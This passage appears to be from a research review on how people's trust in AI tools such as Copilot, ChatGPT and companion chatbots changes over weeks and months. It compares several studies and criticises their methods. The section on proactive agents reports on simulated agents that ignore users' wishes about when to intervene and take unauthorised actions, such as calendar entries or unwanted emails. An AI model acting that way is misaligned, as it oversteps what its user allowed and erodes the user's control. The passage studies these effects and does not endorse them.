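Unlike the student study, a trial at a large software company had a control group. In *Dear Diary*, Butler, Suh and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned engineers who were new to Copilot either to use it for three weeks or to keep working without generative AI. They compared 35 people with Copilot and 29 without. Among those with Copilot, agreement with "I like using AI coding tools" rose from 2.72 to 3.61, and agreement that the tools are useful rose from 2.93 to 3.51. Trust did not change significantly.

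Engineers in the trial became more convinced that they had a unique set of technical skills, and the increase was about the same with Copilot (4.22 before, 4.46 after) and without it (4.23 before, 4.46 after). If the trial had not included a control group, the increase could have been mistaken for an effect of Copilot.

The lack of a change in trust is weaker evidence than the rise in liking. With 35 people, a before-and-after comparison reliably detects only changes of about half a standard deviation or more. Many engineers also had little chance to use the tool, because they spent their days in meetings or on email. The participants' 1,235 daily diaries covered productivity and energy but not trust, so they can't show whether trust rose and then fell back.

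Still, if people can come to like a tool and find it useful without trusting it more, as this result suggests, the users in the Claude Code data may also have started using auto-approval without trusting the tool more.

### Students over eight and eighteen months

Trust in AI has fallen as well as risen over longer periods. *A longitudinal study on artificial intelligence adoption* (Polyportis, 2024) surveyed 222 students in the Netherlands about ChatGPT twice, eight months apart. Their trust fell from 3.84 to 3.08 out of 7, and their reported use fell from 3.67 to 3.05.

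Perceived behavioural control fell even more, from 4.93 to 3.50. But this measures whether people believe they can use ChatGPT, not whether they believe they can direct or correct it. Polyportis suggests that new university rules could explain the fall.

Students who used ChatGPT more than average at first tended to use it less than average eight months later (a correlation of −0.25), and the published figures imply a correlation of about −0.13 between students' first and second trust ratings. Both results are odd, because one would expect positive correlations. I therefore find the fall in average trust more convincing than the study's finding that changes in trust predicted changes in use. That finding depends on changes in individual students' answers, and anything that influenced a student's answers on one day could have affected both the trust and the use they reported.

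With only two surveys, a researcher can also miss a change of direction. Renjing Zhang (2026), in *From "usefulness" to "dependence"*, surveyed 524 students in China four times over 18 months about their trust in large language models:

| | June 2024 | December 2024 | June 2025 | December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average trust (1–7) | 4.38 | 3.96 | 3.92 | 4.49 |

The measured change depends on which two surveys are compared. The score fell by 0.46 points between June 2024 and June 2025, rose by 0.57 between the last two surveys, and was almost unchanged between the first and the last.

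Renjing Zhang warns that the study didn't test whether the four averages reflect stages of early enthusiasm, disappointment and then more settled trust. Nearly half the students had already used generative AI for more than six months by the first survey, so the study missed their early enthusiasm. The students were also rating language models in general, which improved a great deal over those 18 months, so the recovery may reflect better models. All 524 students completed all four surveys, which is very unusual. In the Dutch study, only about two-thirds of the students replied to the second invitation. The Chinese sample was also about 81% female and almost entirely from the humanities and social sciences.

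### Four weeks with a chatbot

Weekly ratings can pick up changes that surveys six months apart would miss. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports weekly ratings from people who already used a Replika or Character.ai chatbot for friendship or company. Once a week for four weeks, participants talked to a plain chatbot that the researchers had built on GPT-4.1, then rated it on the same 22 measures they had used for their own companion. The plain chatbot remembered earlier conversations and was instructed only to listen and respond briefly.

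The table shows how much higher they had rated their own companion.

| Measure | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.48 | 0.24 |
| The chatbot's capacity to think, plan and act | 0.15 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| Attachment to it | 0.30 | 0.79 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Perceived safety | −0.14 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.07 |
| Its capacity to feel | 0.77 | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.90 |
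| Discomfort at losing it | 0.65 | 0.65 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

On many measures, the new chatbot did well in week 1, fell behind people's own companions in week 2 and then partly caught up. Perceived safety never differed significantly between the two. Participants consistently thought the new chatbot was less capable of feeling, and they expected to mind losing it less.

Earlier experience probably explains much of the good first week, because people's ratings of their own companion predicted their ratings of the new chatbot. In Hoff and Bashir's terms, people started with initial learned trust and then revised it.

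Dropout can't explain the recovery after week 2. The number of participants fell from 110 in week 1 to 95, 91 and then 84. The 11 people who left after week 2 would have had to rate the chatbot's intelligence more than four points below that week's average for their departure alone to narrow the gap from 0.81 to 0.24.

Hwang and colleagues also estimate that most of the narrowing gaps would close after two to four more conversations. This estimate is much less certain because it extends a U-shaped curve beyond the data. By week 10, the same curve would put the new chatbot's intelligence rating about ten points above that of people's own companions, which is impossible on a seven-point scale.

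These results apply only partly to agents. A user who switches from one agent to another may also judge the new one by the old one at first, so a rating from the first week could poorly predict one from the fourth. But a companion's work is conversation, which the user can judge as it happens, whereas an agent may cite the wrong clause of a lease without the user noticing, or send an email the user didn't want sent. The companion study had no such errors or unauthorised actions, and it didn't measure trust or perceived control.

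Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026), in *Generative Confidants*, examine the link between control and trust more directly. They collected 92 diary entries over two weeks from 24 people who used generative AI for emotional support, and interviewed them afterwards. Being aware of their own control over the conversation helped support people's trust. However, all 24 already used AI this way at least weekly, and they did not repeatedly rate their perceived control or trust, so the study cannot show whether either changed.

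### Substitutes for long use

In *Foundations of Proactive Agents*, 30 people read simulated records of a week with an agent instead of using one themselves. Their trust fell by an average of 1.86 points on a five-point scale when the agent went from respecting the user's wishes about when to step in to ignoring them. It rose by only 1.27 points when the agent went back to respecting them. In the record with a lapse in the middle, trust started at 4.43 and ended at 3.43, although participants thought the agent's final intervention was appropriate (4.71).

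This is good evidence that overstepping can damage trust even when the work is correct, but much weaker evidence about how long the damage lasts. The readers didn't have days in which to forget the lapse, and the agent never saved them any time. A real user might forgive an unauthorised calendar entry after a month of useful work, or get angrier each time it happened. One participant thought that after a wrong action an agent would have to behave well "for a long time", but the records ended after a single return to good behaviour.

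Another shortcut is to compare frequent and infrequent users. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5, while those who used it less often rated it at 2.85. The difference is a medium-to-large effect (*d* of about 0.66).

Bouyzourn and Birch write that frequent use increased trust, but a single survey can't show that. People who trust ChatGPT have more reason to use it, and people who lose trust in it may stop. For example, *Psychological predictors of continued ChatGPT use among university students* argues that students in China who get around access restrictions to use ChatGPT probably liked it more than other students did, even before trying it.

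Two of Bouyzourn and Birch's interviews also show that experience can raise or lower trust. One student's trust grew as he checked ChatGPT's answers and found them close enough. Another began to trust it for finding information, then looked up its references and found that they didn't exist. At the software company that Butler and colleagues studied, engineers who had already used Copilot were more likely than those new to it to call AI coding tools useful (86% compared with 44%), but no more likely to trust them.

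### Long-run changes compared with one session

Because the studies use different scales, the table also gives each change as a share of the distance between the lowest and highest rating.

| Exposure | Change in average trust | Share of the scale |
|---|---|---|
| One essay with an LLM, up to 30 minutes (Park and colleagues) | +0.5 on 1–7 | 8% |
| An 80-minute lecture (Shah and colleagues) | +0.12 on 1–5 | 3% |
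| The ten-day project that followed (Shah and colleagues) | +0.07 on 1–5 | 2% |
| Eight months (Polyportis) | −0.76 on 1–7 | 13% |
| First six months of 18 (Renjing Zhang) | −0.42 on 1–7 | 7% |
| Last six months of 18 (Renjing Zhang) | +0.57 on 1–7 | 10% |

Longer use doesn't reliably bring more change, and what people learn about a system seems to matter more than how long they use it. Jones and colleagues found a gap of 27% of the scale between their best and worst advisers after five conversations with feedback. Over months, people see a mix of successes and failures, and averaging over many users mixes them further.

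These studies variously found an early rise, a fall after failures, a recovery and a plateau, but none followed the same people through all four stages with one unchanged agent. The dip came in the second week with the companion chatbot and lasted from about six to twelve months among the Chinese students, so the similar curves could easily have different causes. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026), a survey of what people would let agents do, lists as future work whether users keep the same limits on an agent's authority after it succeeds or fails.

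It is even less certain how long a change from one session lasts. The best evidence comes from the Copilot students, whose average trust was slightly higher after the project than after the lecture. But 40% of those whose trust rose during the lecture reported a fall within the next ten days. The students' belief that they could predict Copilot's behaviour lasted much better, rising by one point during the lecture and a little more during the project. Shah and colleagues didn't ask whether students felt able to direct, correct or stop Copilot, so the study can't show whether perceived control would have lasted as well.
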